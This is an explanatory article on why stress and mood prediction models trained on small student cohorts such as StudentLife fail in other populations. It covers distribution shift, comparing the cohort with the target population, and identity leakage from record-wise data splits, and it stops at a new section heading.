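# Stress and mood models trained on small student cohorts: why they fail elsewhere and how to find out before deployment

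## How stress and mood models are built, and why students are so often the subjects

Stress and mood models are computer programs that estimate how a person feels from phone or smartwatch data. The device collects this data through passive sensing, which means it records location, movement, phone use or heart rate without the person doing anything. The wider practice of inferring a person's health or behaviour from data produced by their own devices is called digital phenotyping. Its appeal is early warning, since a phone can collect data all day, not only when the person fills in a questionnaire.

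Many of these models were trained on data from a few dozen students at one university. A model's cohort is the group of people whose data was used to build it, and its target population is the group someone wants to use it on. A model can do well on its cohort and badly on its target population, and users can't tell this from the output because the app shows a score either way.

### From sensor readings to a score

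Phones have no sensor that measures mood, so software must first turn raw sensor readings into measures of behaviour, in several steps that each have their own errors. The usual starting point for this research is StudentLife, a 2013 study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *StudentLife* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes an app that used the accelerometer to classify the phone's owner every two seconds as still, walking, running, cycling or driving. If enough readings in a ten-minute period indicated movement, the app counted the period as active and added it to a daily total. It used the microphone to detect human voices and then conversations, without recording what anyone said. It estimated sleep from darkness, silence, stillness and a locked phone, with an accuracy of about 32 minutes.

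The researchers tracked movement inside buildings using Wi-Fi signals. They could do this because Dartmouth's network staff gave them a map of every access point on campus. A team elsewhere would have to obtain a map of its own site.

The next step condenses all this into features, the columns of numbers that a model takes as input, such as hours at home, number of places visited, number of unlocks and hours asleep. For example, Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, pooled the StudentLife data with data from patients with schizophrenia. They computed eight quantities, such as time on foot and distance travelled, for the whole day and for each of four six-hour blocks. With bedtime, waking time and sleep duration, this made 43 features. They dropped every StudentLife day with fewer than 19 hours of data and averaged the remaining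 days over three-day windows, so a student's answer on day 6 was paired with behaviour from days 4 to 6. A 44th feature counted the missing days.

Training the model also requires a label, the answer it has to predict. In daily-life studies this is usually a self-report. Momentary ratings are answers to short questions that pop up on the phone during the day. The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire on nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The shorter PHQ-4 has two questions on depression and two on anxiety, for a total of 0 to 12.

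Labels are less reliable than they look. Two recent analyses of the same Dartmouth dataset sort the same PHQ-4 scores into "normal", "mild", "moderate" and "severe", but *Unlocking Mental Health* (Xuan, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) ends the normal band at 2, while *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (2026) ends it at 3. A student who scores 3 is therefore "mild" in the first analysis and "normal" in the second. Stress labels are even less reliable. One StudentLife question offered "a little stressed", "definitely stressed", "stressed out", "feeling good" and "feeling great", numbered 1 to 5 in that order, so using the raw codes as a scale makes "feeling great" the highest level of stress. The perceived stress scale, the longer questionnaire in the study, only supports comparisons within one sample, as Wang and colleagues themselves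 point out.

Features and labels then go to a learning algorithm. Adler and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the mistakes of the earlier ones. Their model predicted the rating itself. When the aim is to flag people, researchers more commonly train a classifier. They split the labels into two groups (say, PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more and scores below 10), and the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each person.

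### What the performance figures mean

Suppose a classifier scores ten students whose data it has never seen. Two of them have a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more and are called "depressed" here for brevity, although a questionnaire is not a diagnosis. That proportion is realistic, since 8 of the 40 StudentLife participants with a PHQ-9 result scored that high at the start of term. The classifier's scores and the second group of ten students, from another campus, are invented.

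| | Scores of the two depressed students | Scores of the other eight | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same campus | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Another campus | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.48, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the first campus, pairing each of the two depressed students with each of the eight others gives 16 pairs. The depressed student at 0.80 outranks all eight and the one at 0.40 outranks six, so the AUROC is 14 out of 16, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

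To decide whom to call, a counselling service needs an alarm threshold as well as a ranking. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags one of the two depressed students and correctly leaves seven of the other eight unflagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two shares, (1/2 + 7/8) / 2, or 0.69. Plain accuracy is higher, at 8 out of 10, but a program that never flags anyone has the same plain accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the value for guessing.

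AUROC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The ten scores in the first row add up to 3.5, so if they are read as risks, they predict three or four cases where there are two. Halving every score would bring the total close to the true count without changing the AUROC.

Researchers with a small cohort can rarely set aside ten students for testing, so they use cross-validation. They divide the cohort into five groups, for example, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. In the leave-one-subject-out version that Adler and colleagues used, each test group is a single person. In external validation, researchers test a finished model, without changing it, on people from another place, time or population. The second row of the table shows this kind of test, in which the model gets only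 9 of 16 pairs right.

### Forty-eight students in one class

Every participant in StudentLife came from one course, CS65 Smartphone Programming, taught in spring 2013 at Dartmouth, a selective private university in the north-eastern United States. Of the 75 students in the class, 60 joined the study. Seven later left it and five dropped the course, and Wang and colleagues removed their data. The remaining 48 participants were 38 men and 10 women; 23 were Caucasian, 23 Asian and 2 African-American. Dartmouth calls them undergraduates on its project page, although 18 were graduate students.

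The 2014 paper reports correlations over ten weeks but contains no mood classifier. Students who slept less had higher depression scores (r = −0.36 at the start of term, −0.38 at the end), and those who were around more daytime conversations felt less stressed (r = −0.52 with the questionnaire from the start of term). One programming class has influenced research for so long mainly because the team also released the data, and other groups built models on them.

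Its successor, the College Experience Study, is much larger. It followed two intakes of Dartmouth first-years throughout their degrees, from 2017 to 2022, using phone sensing and a weekly PHQ-4. It covers the time before, during and after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, which no ten-week study could do. Xuan and colleagues count 215 students in the public dataset, 146 of them women, while *Predicting and Understanding College Student Mental Health with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025) reports 217. *Capturing the College Experience* (2024), the study's main paper, lists frequent updates to phone operating systems among the threats to complete data.

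The later study followed more than 200 students for four years, which removes some of the weaknesses of StudentLife, but it took place at the same college. In Dartmouth's *Study Tracks Shifts in Student Mental Health During College* (2024), first author Subigya Nepal said of the results: "We don't know yet how it will translate to campuses nationwide". Andrew Campbell, who led both studies, called Dartmouth small and very tight-knit, and expected very similar trends at a college with similar attributes. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't cover most students, who attend colleges with different attributes.

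### Why students

Researchers study students mostly because it is convenient. The StudentLife team recruited in a lecture hall, obtained grades from the registrar, and lent phones to students who needed them for their coursework anyway. The professor who ran the study also used the data while teaching, giving two students who had stopped handing in work an "incomplete" instead of a failing grade.

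Students also cost little to recruit. StudentLife participants received T-shirts and entry into a prize draw for ten wristbands and ten phones. *Causal Factors of Anxiety and Depression in College Students* (Huckins, DaSilva and colleagues, 2020) reports that College Experience Study participants could choose between course credit and 10 US dollars for each week of answers, so a full 40-week year cost at most 400 dollars per person.

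Students also tend to keep taking part once enrolled. Participants in the College Experience Study answered in 80% of the possible weeks of their first year. The StudentLife team received between 81% and 87% of the possible sensor data, helped by emails to anyone whose phone stopped sending data. An app without prizes and reminders will probably collect less. *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress* (Zakai and Alharthi, 2025) cites an earlier review in which Melcher and colleagues argued that students suit this research because nearly all of them have smartphones and are willing to take part. The argument is sound for recruitment, but it has no bearing on whether the resulting model suits anyone else.

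Studying similar students also has a scientific advantage, because less background variation makes an effect easier to detect. *App-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment of Problematic Smartphone Use During Examination Weeks* (2025) draws on students at a single university in Ulsan, South Korea, all of whom lived in dormitories. Their shared rules, campus and examination timetable made their movements alike. But this similarity also means that the data contain few examples of how stress looks in someone who commutes, works nights or has children.

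### How common small samples still are

Stress detection research still relies heavily on small cohorts. In *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in college-age people, published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 84 reused an existing dataset, and 67 of the 84, half of all the studies reviewed, used the Wearable Stress and Affect Detection dataset. It contains data from 15 people, 12 men and 3 women, whose mean age of 27.5 is above the 18 to 24 range that the review set out to cover. Only 4 of the 134 studies justified their sample size, and 37 did not report the sex of their participants.

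Studies of patients have somewhat larger samples, but their models are no better tested. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 studies of people with diagnosed disorders. The median sample was about 60 people, 32 of the studies had fewer than 100, and only one included external validation.

### What can change between the cohort and everyone else

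Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Three kinds matter here, and they need different remedies. In the usual notation, x stands for the features, y for the label and p for how often something occurs.

*A shift in inputs* means that p(x) changes while p(y | x), the relation between behaviour and stress or mood, stays the same. The pandemic changed the inputs at Dartmouth within weeks. According to Dartmouth, students' phones were unlocked for nearly 33 minutes (19%) longer than before, and time in physical activity fell by 52 minutes (27%). A model trained in 2019 would have received combinations of values for which it had few or no training examples. But real shifts seldom occur in isolation, and reported stress also rose by more than 10% in the same period.

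*A shift in prevalence*, the share of people who have the condition, means that p(y) changes while stressed and unstressed people each behave as they did before. StudentLife participants started the term relaxed and were most stressed around midterms and finals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are highly stressed at midterm, and a model flags half of them and one in eight of the rest, as in the first row of the table. It flags 200 students, 100 of them correctly. In the first week of term, when only 50 students are highly stressed, the same model flags about 144 students, 25 of them correctly. A counsellor who calls every flagged student would find that about one in six is highly stressed, compared with half at midterm. AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same in both weeks.

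*Concept shift* is a change in how the inputs relate to the label, so that the same behaviour means something different. The College Experience Study contains a possible case. Xuan and colleagues found that longer daily phone use went with worse PHQ-4 scores among men (r = 0.21) and very slightly better ones among women (r = −0.04). Across all students the correlation was only 0.03. A model fitted to a class that is four-fifths male, as StudentLife's was, could treat long phone use as a warning sign and then raise false alarms about women. However, phone use accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the men's scores, and with only 69 men, a few heavy users in poor health could produce much of the correlation. The paper's very small p-values reflect the number of daily records, not the number of students.

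If only the prevalence of a condition has shifted, new data on how common it is can be enough to correct the predicted risks. This correction will not fix a concept shift, because the rule the model learned is wrong for its new users.

### The forty-ninth student

Even careful cross-validation within a cohort cannot reveal most of this. A model that performs well on held-out StudentLife participants would probably perform well on a forty-ninth member of the class, who would live on the same campus, attend the same lecture on the same mornings and struggle with the same programming assignment in the same week. Even this assumes that the student finishes the course. The twelve who left are missing from the data, and someone who abandons a demanding course halfway through may be exactly the person a stress model should detect.

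Whether a model works can only be judged for specified people, places and periods. When Adler and colleagues surveyed the literature in 2022, they found that researchers had trained and tested most such models within a single study. Even a test labelled "external validation" may not cover a change in all three. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* (2026) presents a model trained on the 48 StudentLife participants and tested externally on the College Experience Study. The test covers a change of people and time, with newer phones and at least four years between the datasets, but not a change of place, because both groups went to Dartmouth.

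## Comparing the cohort with the people the model will serve

The first check on a stress or mood model compares the study cohort with the target population, and it needs only a description of the original study. It starts with a written claim that states whom the model will assess, where and when, from which device, and what someone will decide from its output. "This model detects stress" is too vague for this purpose. A usable claim would be "This model uses night-shift workers' own phones to pick out those who are highly stressed, so that occupational health can call them." Each part of the claim then gets a row in a table, with the cohort in one column and the target population in the next.

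Suppose a team has trained a stress model on 60 students at one university during a ten-week term. Its inputs are lectures attended, hours in the library, conversations between 9 am and 6 pm, and sleep between midnight and 9 am. A hospital now wants to use it on its night staff. Comparing the students with the night staff helps to separate the differences that would make the model fail from those that only call for more testing.

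### Students as stand-ins for everyone else

Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about people in general from studies of students. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called such samples WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cite a count of leading journals in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. The review found differences between societies even in susceptibility to visual illusions. It leaves out mental disorders and personality, where researchers already expect people to differ, so it gives reason for caution but doesn't measure how badly a stress model will do elsewhere.

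*On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (Peterson, 2001) is more relevant because it examines relationships between variables, and a model is a collection of relationships between behaviour and a label. It combines 30 meta-analyses covering 65 behavioural or psychological relationships. Results from students often differed from those of other adults in size and even in direction, and the differences followed no pattern, so there can be no standard correction for student data.

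Peterson also found students' answers slightly more alike than other people's. But Hanel and Vione (2016), in *Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?*, used survey data from 59 countries and found that students varied as much as the general public on five personality traits and seven attitudes. Students were less conscientious than the public in Brazil, China and Germany, and more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. The personality scales had only two questions per trait and low reliability, but the attitude scales were better and gave the same result. For sensing, however, similar routines matter more than similar opinions, and students on one campus can share a routine even if their opinions differ.

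Basil takes a more permissive view in *Student Samples in Research*, a handbook chapter. Basil considers it risky to describe a whole population from student data, but more acceptable to use such data when a result rests on a clear mechanism that does not vary. By that standard, a link between stress and lost sleep is more likely to hold among nurses than a link between stress and hours in the library.

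### Age, income and family

*Attitudes toward the pandemic and COVID-19 vaccination intention among German university students* (2022) shows how much students can differ from the general population. The students had a mean age of 23, compared with 44 in the general population sample. Only 4% had children under 18, compared with 29%, and 94% had at least 12 years of education, compared with 56%. The difference in parenthood matters because sleep interrupted by a child looks much like an anxious student's sleep in phone data.

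Students can differ from the people a model will serve even when both groups are the same age. Wild, Kyröläinen and Kuperman (2022), in *How representative are student convenience samples?*, compared the literacy of students and other groups in 32 countries. In the median country, students scored 0.56 standard deviations above the population aged 16 to 65, and 0.55 above non-students aged 16 to 25. This is only indirect evidence about stress models, which don't use literacy as an input.

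The same reading can also mean different things at different ages. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* that a short distance for a 22-year-old in a city may be a long one for a 78-year-old in the country. Income matters too, since people who can't afford the fare travel less whatever their mood. This row should compare age, income, caring duties and living arrangements in the two groups. Psychology papers commonly report only age and gender, as Henrich and colleagues note, so getting the rest may require emailing the researchers.

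### Shared places and timetables

On a campus, researchers can know where participants are meant to be. Every StudentLife participant had the programming class on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays from 10:00 to 11:05, so a phone in a dormitory at 10:30 on a Monday meant a missed class. Researchers could not infer that from the same location reading without the shared timetable. Even at Dartmouth, the significance of a missed class was uncertain. Attendance began the term at 75%, and by the end only 25% of the class attended all their classes, but Wang and colleagues found no correlation between attendance and grades.

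Location data presents the same difficulty. *Correlates of Stress in the College Environment* (DaSilva, Huckins and colleagues, 2019) analysed 72 students at Dartmouth, where more than 90% of students live on campus and everyone must have a meal plan. The researchers classified every building by its main function. Time in study locations was the strongest predictor of stress, but an increase of one standard deviation was associated with only a 0.07 standard deviation increase in stress. Stressed students also spent less time in dining halls, which the researchers took to mean that they were eating less. That inference depends on the meal plan, since a nurse who never enters the hospital canteen may be bringing food from home.

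"Home" is another example. Xuan and colleagues found that longer phone use at home was associated with worse PHQ-4 scores among men (r = 0.15), while phone use in dormitories was not (r = −0.01). Both correlations come from one college and even the larger is weak, but "home" may still mean something different for students, many of whom have two homes, than for nurses, who mostly have one.

Time windows are a more serious problem for the hospital. Wang and colleagues based theirs on class hours and bedtimes, with day running from 9 am to 6 pm, evening until midnight and night until 9 am. DaSilva and colleagues used the same windows. A nurse who finishes at 8 am and sleeps from 9:30 am to 4:30 pm has almost no conversations in the "day" window and no sleep in the "night" window. In StudentLife, both few daytime conversations and short sleep went with higher stress. A model with those rules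 would therefore predict higher stress for this nurse on both measures, despite seven hours of good sleep.

Filling in this row requires the shift pattern and a list of every feature that depends on a building map, a class timetable or a fixed clock time.

### The term calendar

Deadlines can change students' stress and behaviour at the same time. In StudentLife, stress rose at midterm, when deadlines peaked in weeks 4 and 5. Sleep dropped at midterm and reached its lowest point in the last week of term. Gym visits fell sharply at midterm and never recovered, and physical activity was lowest on day 36, when the class was finishing its hardest programming assignment. A model trained on such data can learn a link between gym visits and stress even if skipping the gym doesn't affect how anyone feels, because the same deadline caused both. Wang and colleagues say that other hardships, such as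 illness or conflict with a roommate, could explain the stress, and that they don't know whether other students or institutions would show the same cycle.

Part of the pattern recurred, at least at Dartmouth. DaSilva and colleagues followed a later group there in winter or spring and again found that stress rose over the term, with a bump near the middle. In the student newspaper article *Student mental health declined at start of pandemic, Dartmouth study shows* (The Dartmouth, 2021), StudentLife's leader, Andrew Campbell, said that even during breaks, anxiety and stress rose two weeks before students returned.

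Wearable data also vary with the academic calendar. *Investigating Stress-Related Heart Rate Behavior and Rhythm in College Students* (Ziyadidegan, Javid and Sasangohar, 2026) found that heart-rate patterns associated with stress were more chaotic at the start of the semester. *Effects of a brief resonance frequency breathing intervention on heart rate variability* (2026) cites earlier work in which students' heart rate variability fell during exam periods and recovered afterwards.

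Students' routines also change within a single institution. *DEPRESS*, a dataset from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, covers three semesters from June 2020 to May 2021. In the first semester, all students lived at home and took classes online. By the third, most lived on campus, though most classes were still online.

Evaluators can compare the dates of data collection, and the students' deadlines and holidays, with the target population's calendar. Hospitals, for example, have rota changes and winter surges but no midterms. Comparing the model with one that uses only the date would show how much of the model's performance comes from the academic calendar.

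### Phones and sensors

Of the 48 StudentLife participants, 37 carried the study's Nexus 4 as a second phone. Unlocks of a second phone may reflect homework and the study's questions more than social life, so the same count may mean something different on a person's only phone. The sleep estimate relied partly on darkness, so it has a weaker signal for someone who sleeps at noon in a bright room. The researchers checked its bedtimes against wristbands worn by only ten students.

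A model can use missing readings as a feature. In a sample of 57 students, Müller and colleagues found that those with more depressive symptoms had fewer location records. A model that learned this pattern could assign a higher risk to anyone whose phone records location less often to save battery.

A useful comparison includes the operating system, the phone models, how often each sensor records, and where people keep their phones at work. If night staff leave their phones in lockers, the model has no data from the hours that matter most to the hospital.

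### What the same score means in different groups

Psychologists test whether a questionnaire works alike in two groups by checking its measurement invariance. The usual model describes the answer to each question as

answer = τ + λ × (underlying stress) + error,

where the loading λ is how steeply answers rise with stress and the intercept τ is where they start. Zhou, Xu and Rief (2020), in *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, explain the three levels. Configural invariance means that the questions group together in the same way. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal, and scalar invariance that the intercepts are equal too. Comparing average scores between groups requires scalar invariance, at least for some of the questions.

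Cañete-Massé, Krieger and colleagues (2025) compared students and employees directly in *Measurement invariance and cross-linguistic validation of the PSS-4 in university context*. They gave the four-question perceived stress scale to 1,810 students and 1,060 staff at the University of Barcelona. The loadings matched, but scalar invariance failed between students and staff, as it did between men and women and between languages. Equally stressed students and staff may therefore get different totals. If staff scored half a point higher on each question than equally stressed students, their totals would be two points higher, and a cut-off of 6 would flag employees who were no more stressed than a student scoring 4.

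The PHQ-9 has a better record of working the same way across groups. *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* (2022) used national surveys of 6,054 people in the UK, Ireland, Spain and Italy, and found the questions largely free of bias by age, sex and country. In Germany, *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the PHQ-9* (2024) found invariance across age, gender and education, but the result for income was inconclusive. *Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* (2026) reports that scores in Argentina were comparable across genders and ages, and between people who answered online and by telephone.

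There are exceptions. Zhou and colleagues found only partial scalar invariance between 413 Chinese and 416 German students, and they cite work that found bias between Turkish immigrants and Germans in the questions on sleep, appetite and loss of interest. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* (2019), which supports comparisons within Peru, describes a Dutch study of patients at high risk of depression in which the sleep question was more closely tied to depression in women and the question on loss of interest was more closely tied to it in men.

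None of these studies compared night workers with day workers. The PHQ-9 includes questions about trouble sleeping and tiredness, and a night worker could score points on both because of the rota. Staff may also give lower ratings if they think a manager will see them. Concept shift is possible even if the labels are comparable.

For this row, get the exact wording, the language, the cut-off and the setting in which people answered.

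### Who is missing

DaSilva and colleagues started with 95 students and analysed 72. They removed people whose phones had technical problems and people who ignored more than half of the stress questions. The second rule may have removed some of the most stressed students, as dropout may have done in StudentLife.

Data-cleaning rules matter as much as dropouts. Wang and colleagues deleted data from phones that students had left in their dormitories during the day. A hospital that applied this rule to staff who keep their phones in lockers would delete the data from every shift. The comparison therefore requires the number of people invited, enrolled and analysed, the reason for each loss, and the rules for discarding days.

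### Restriction of range

A model can only learn the effect of something that varies in its training data. The precision of a feature's weight in a simple regression shows why. Its standard error is roughly

σ / (s × √n),

where σ is the spread of stress due to everything else, s is the spread (standard deviation) of the feature, and n is the number of people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every extra ten minutes of commuting adds 1 point of stress on a 40-point scale, and that stress varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 6 points. Among 60 working adults whose commutes have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Among 60 students whose walks to class have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the standard error would be about 2.6 points. In roughly one such student cohort in three, the estimate would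 be negative, so longer commutes would appear to reduce stress. Many algorithms drop features with so little predictive value, and the model's predictions then leave out commuting even for people who spend two hours a day on it.

Researchers sometimes narrow the range further. DaSilva and colleagues discarded the days in the top 2.5% for distance travelled because day trips distorted the location data. Discarding them is sensible for a study of campus life, but it removes the only days that resemble a long commute.

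Low variation in the other causes of stress does the opposite, making the features that do vary look more predictive. Suppose missed lectures account for a spread of 2 points of stress. If all other causes have a spread of 6 points, the correlation between missed lectures and stress is 2 / √(2² + 6²), or 0.32. If students live such similar lives that the other causes have a spread of only 3 points, the correlation rises to 0.55, even though a missed lecture has the same effect on stress in both cases.

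This may partly explain why Müller and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.82 among 57 students but 0.57 among 5,262 app users across the United States. It is probably not the whole reason, because training separate models on more uniform subgroups of the app users did not restore performance.

### A completed comparison

The table applies the rows to the invented student model and hospital. The last column shows whether each row alone would justify refusing to accept the claim that the model, as it stands, can pick out highly stressed night staff.

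| Row | 60-student cohort | Night-shift staff | How the model could mislead | Refuse on this row alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, income, family | Aged 18 to 24, few with children | Aged 22 to 64, many with children or second jobs | Childcare looks like insomnia or withdrawal | No, but test by age and family situation |
| Places and timetable | Lectures, library, sleep at night | Wards, no lectures, sleep by day | Two inputs disappear and two change their meaning | Yes |
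| Calendar | One ten-week term with midterms | Rotas all year, winter surges | The model may have learned the deadlines | No, but test across a full year |
| Phone | Android phones lent by the study, carried all day | Own phones of many types, in lockers during shifts | No data from working hours | Yes, if the claim covers stress during shifts |
| Label | "How stressed are you?", 1 to 5, asked by researchers | Same question, asked by the employer | The students' cut-off may not fit staff | Yes, if the hospital keeps that cut-off |
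| Missing people | 15 students removed for skipping questions | Staff too busy to answer at 4 am | The most stressed may be absent from training | No, but find out who they were |
| Decision | None, research only | A call from occupational health | False alarms use up staff time, and their number depends on how common high stress is | No for a call, yes for changing someone's shifts |

The timetable row gives the clearest reason to reject the model. Night staff have no lecture attendance or library hours to record, and the sleep and conversation windows fall at the wrong time of day for them. Measuring sleep from the end of each person's shift would fix the sleep input, but the team would then have to retrain the model on night workers and test it as a new one.

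How much the phone and label rows matter depends on how the claim is worded. The hospital could give staff wristbands that are allowed on the ward, although the model would need retraining for the new sensor. It could also set a new cut-off from staff's own answers, or use the scores only to rank staff against one another. The age row is a weaker ground for refusal, although it looks like the most obvious mismatch in the table. Some links between behaviour and stress may hold at 50 as they do at 20, and the hospital can test this.

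## Checking how the data were split between training and testing

The second check is to find out how the researchers tested the model, using the methods section of their paper or, better, their code. Stress studies collect many records per person, often one for each day of a term. A record-wise split randomly assigns each record to the training or test set, so nearly everyone has days in both. A split by person keeps all of a person's records in the same set. Record-wise splits can make a useless model look excellent through leakage, where the model gets information about the test data that it would not have in real use.

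### Recognising the student instead of the stress

Suppose ten students take part in a 30-day study. Each is either stressed every day or never stressed, and each first unlocks their phone within five minutes of their own usual time every morning. Unlock times are unrelated to stress.

| Usual first unlock | 6:30 | 7:00 | 7:30 | 8:00 | 8:30 | 9:00 | 9:30 | 10:00 | 10:30 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
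| Stressed? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For each test day, the model finds the training day with the closest first unlock time and copies that day's label. A record-wise split that holds out a fifth of the 300 days leaves about 24 days per student for training. If the first unlock on a test day is at 8:32, the closest training day belongs to the 8:30 student, because everyone else's first unlocks are more than 20 minutes away. The model copies that student's label and is right. The same happens on every other test day, so the model's accuracy is 100%.

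If we instead leave out one student at a time, the closest training days to the 8:30 student's come from the 8:00 and 9:00 students. Both are unstressed, so the model is wrong on all 30 of the 8:30 student's days. It is right on every day for the 6:30 student and on about half the days for the 7:00 student. Its accuracy over all ten students is about 50%, the same as guessing. The record-wise score came entirely from identity confounding, in which a model predicts the label by identifying which student the data came from.

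Real students are also easy to recognise. *From Coordinates to Context* (2025) trained a classifier to identify StudentLife participants from simple statistics of each day's latitude and longitude, such as the mean and maximum. It picked the right student 73% of the time when trained on 80% of the days, and 57% of the time when trained on 20%. Among the features the researchers built themselves, a student's class schedule revealed the most about identity. A model can therefore tell people apart even after their names are removed from a dataset.

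### How much the split changes the score

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared splitting by person with splitting by record, using phone recordings of 30 people who were sitting, standing, lying down, walking or using stairs. The recordings were divided into 10,299 records of 2.56 seconds each. With data from only two people, the classifier's error was 27% when the data were split by person and 2% when they were split by record. With all 30 people, the person-wise error fell to between 7% and 9%, depending on the number of folds, but the record-wise error stayed at about 2%, so it didn't show that adding people had improved the model.

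They also simulated patients and healthy people, so that they could compare each test with the true error. Each simulated reading y was

y = aβ + bu + cv + dε,

where β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a quirk that stays the same across a person's records, v changes from record to record, and ε is general noise. The constants a, b, c and d set the size of each part. The researchers trained classifiers on 4 to 32 simulated people with 100 records each, then tried them on ten new ones. The error by person was close to the error on the new people, while the record-wise error was much too low. The gap was widest with few people, because a classifier can easily tell a handful of people apart. Small student cohorts are therefore where a record-wise split does the most damage.

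Splitting data by record instead of by person was a common mistake at the time. Of 62 papers that used wearables or phones to predict clinical outcomes, 28 did this. Their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in the papers that split by person. The papers studied different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often.

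*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both a random split and a split by person. The study followed 24 undergraduates at the University of Colorado Boulder for up to a year. The students rated their sadness, interest, happiness, irritability and stress once a day, and the model predicted these ratings from 21 measures of sleep, movement and phone use. Under the random split, the model's R², the share of variation it explained, ranged from 0.14 for sadness to 0.38 for happiness. Under the split by person, R² was between −0.11 and 0.01, where 0 means that a model does no better than always predicting the average.

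A model whose only input was the participant's ID number reached an R² of 0.17 to 0.50, and a model with the ID and all the phone data reached 0.18 to 0.49. Up to a year of phone data therefore added almost nothing to the ID. With 24 people, testing on participants left out of training is imprecise, and a larger cohort might reveal a weak signal, but the random split did not reveal the problem at all. In an eight-country mood study, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.51 when the model was tested on new people.

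The drop is sometimes smaller. In *From Coordinates to Context*, accuracy at predicting daily stress was 65% to 68% under a random split and 60% to 62% on students left out of training. Daily stress varies within a person, so recognizing the student helps a model less than it would with a stable label. The two tests also balanced the classes differently, which could account for part of the gap. Accuracy varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 14 to 18 percentage points.

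In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) found that when they split the data by person, one Parkinson's disease model kept some value for new people and another did not. The first, which detected the disease from voice recordings, fell from an AUROC of 0.892 to 0.780, although they also changed how it weighted the two classes. The second, which estimated symptom severity from about 140 recordings per person, fell from an R² of 0.105 to −0.037, with the split as the only change.

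Papers don't always report how the data were split. Saeb and colleagues counted a study as record-wise if it had more folds than participants, if it described a random split of the whole dataset, or if the same participant ID appeared in both the training and test sets. An evaluator with access to the code can check the IDs in a few minutes.

### Measuring identity confounding

If a study has already used a record-wise split, a permutation test can show how much of the score comes from identity. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, proposed these steps:

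1. Split the records at random, as the original study did.
2. Shuffle the labels between people, giving all of a person's records the same new label.
3. Train the model on the shuffled labels and compute its AUROC on the test records, using the shuffled labels as the right answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 1,000 shuffles).

Shuffling the labels between people removes any link between the features and the disease, but each person's training and test records still share a label. A model that can't identify people from their records would average an AUROC of 0.5, so any higher average is due to identity confounding.

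The researchers tried this on smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, with at least 100 recordings per person. The shuffled AUROCs centred on 0.95. The AUROC with the real labels was in the middle of the shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. On a finger-tapping task with 22 people, the real AUROC was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, so the classifier had learned to detect the disease as well as recognise individuals. The shuffled AUROCs fell as the number of people rose, as Saeb and colleagues' simulation would suggest.

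A quicker check is to train the same kind of model to predict the participant's ID. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with children's movements and identified every child perfectly. But this check shows only that a model could use identity, while the permutation test measures how much doing so improves its performance.

The permutation test requires one fixed label per person, so it suits a model that predicts whether a student's PHQ-9 score was 10 or more at the end of term, but not one that predicts daily stress ratings. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggested restricted permutations for such cases and left the details to later work. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* gives an example of a restricted permutation, in which labels were shuffled only among people of the same sex or from the same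 site. For daily stress, researchers could shuffle each student's ratings among that student's own days. If the model scores as well on the shuffled ratings as on the real ones, it predicts which students are usually stressed but not on which days.

### Other ways for test data to leak

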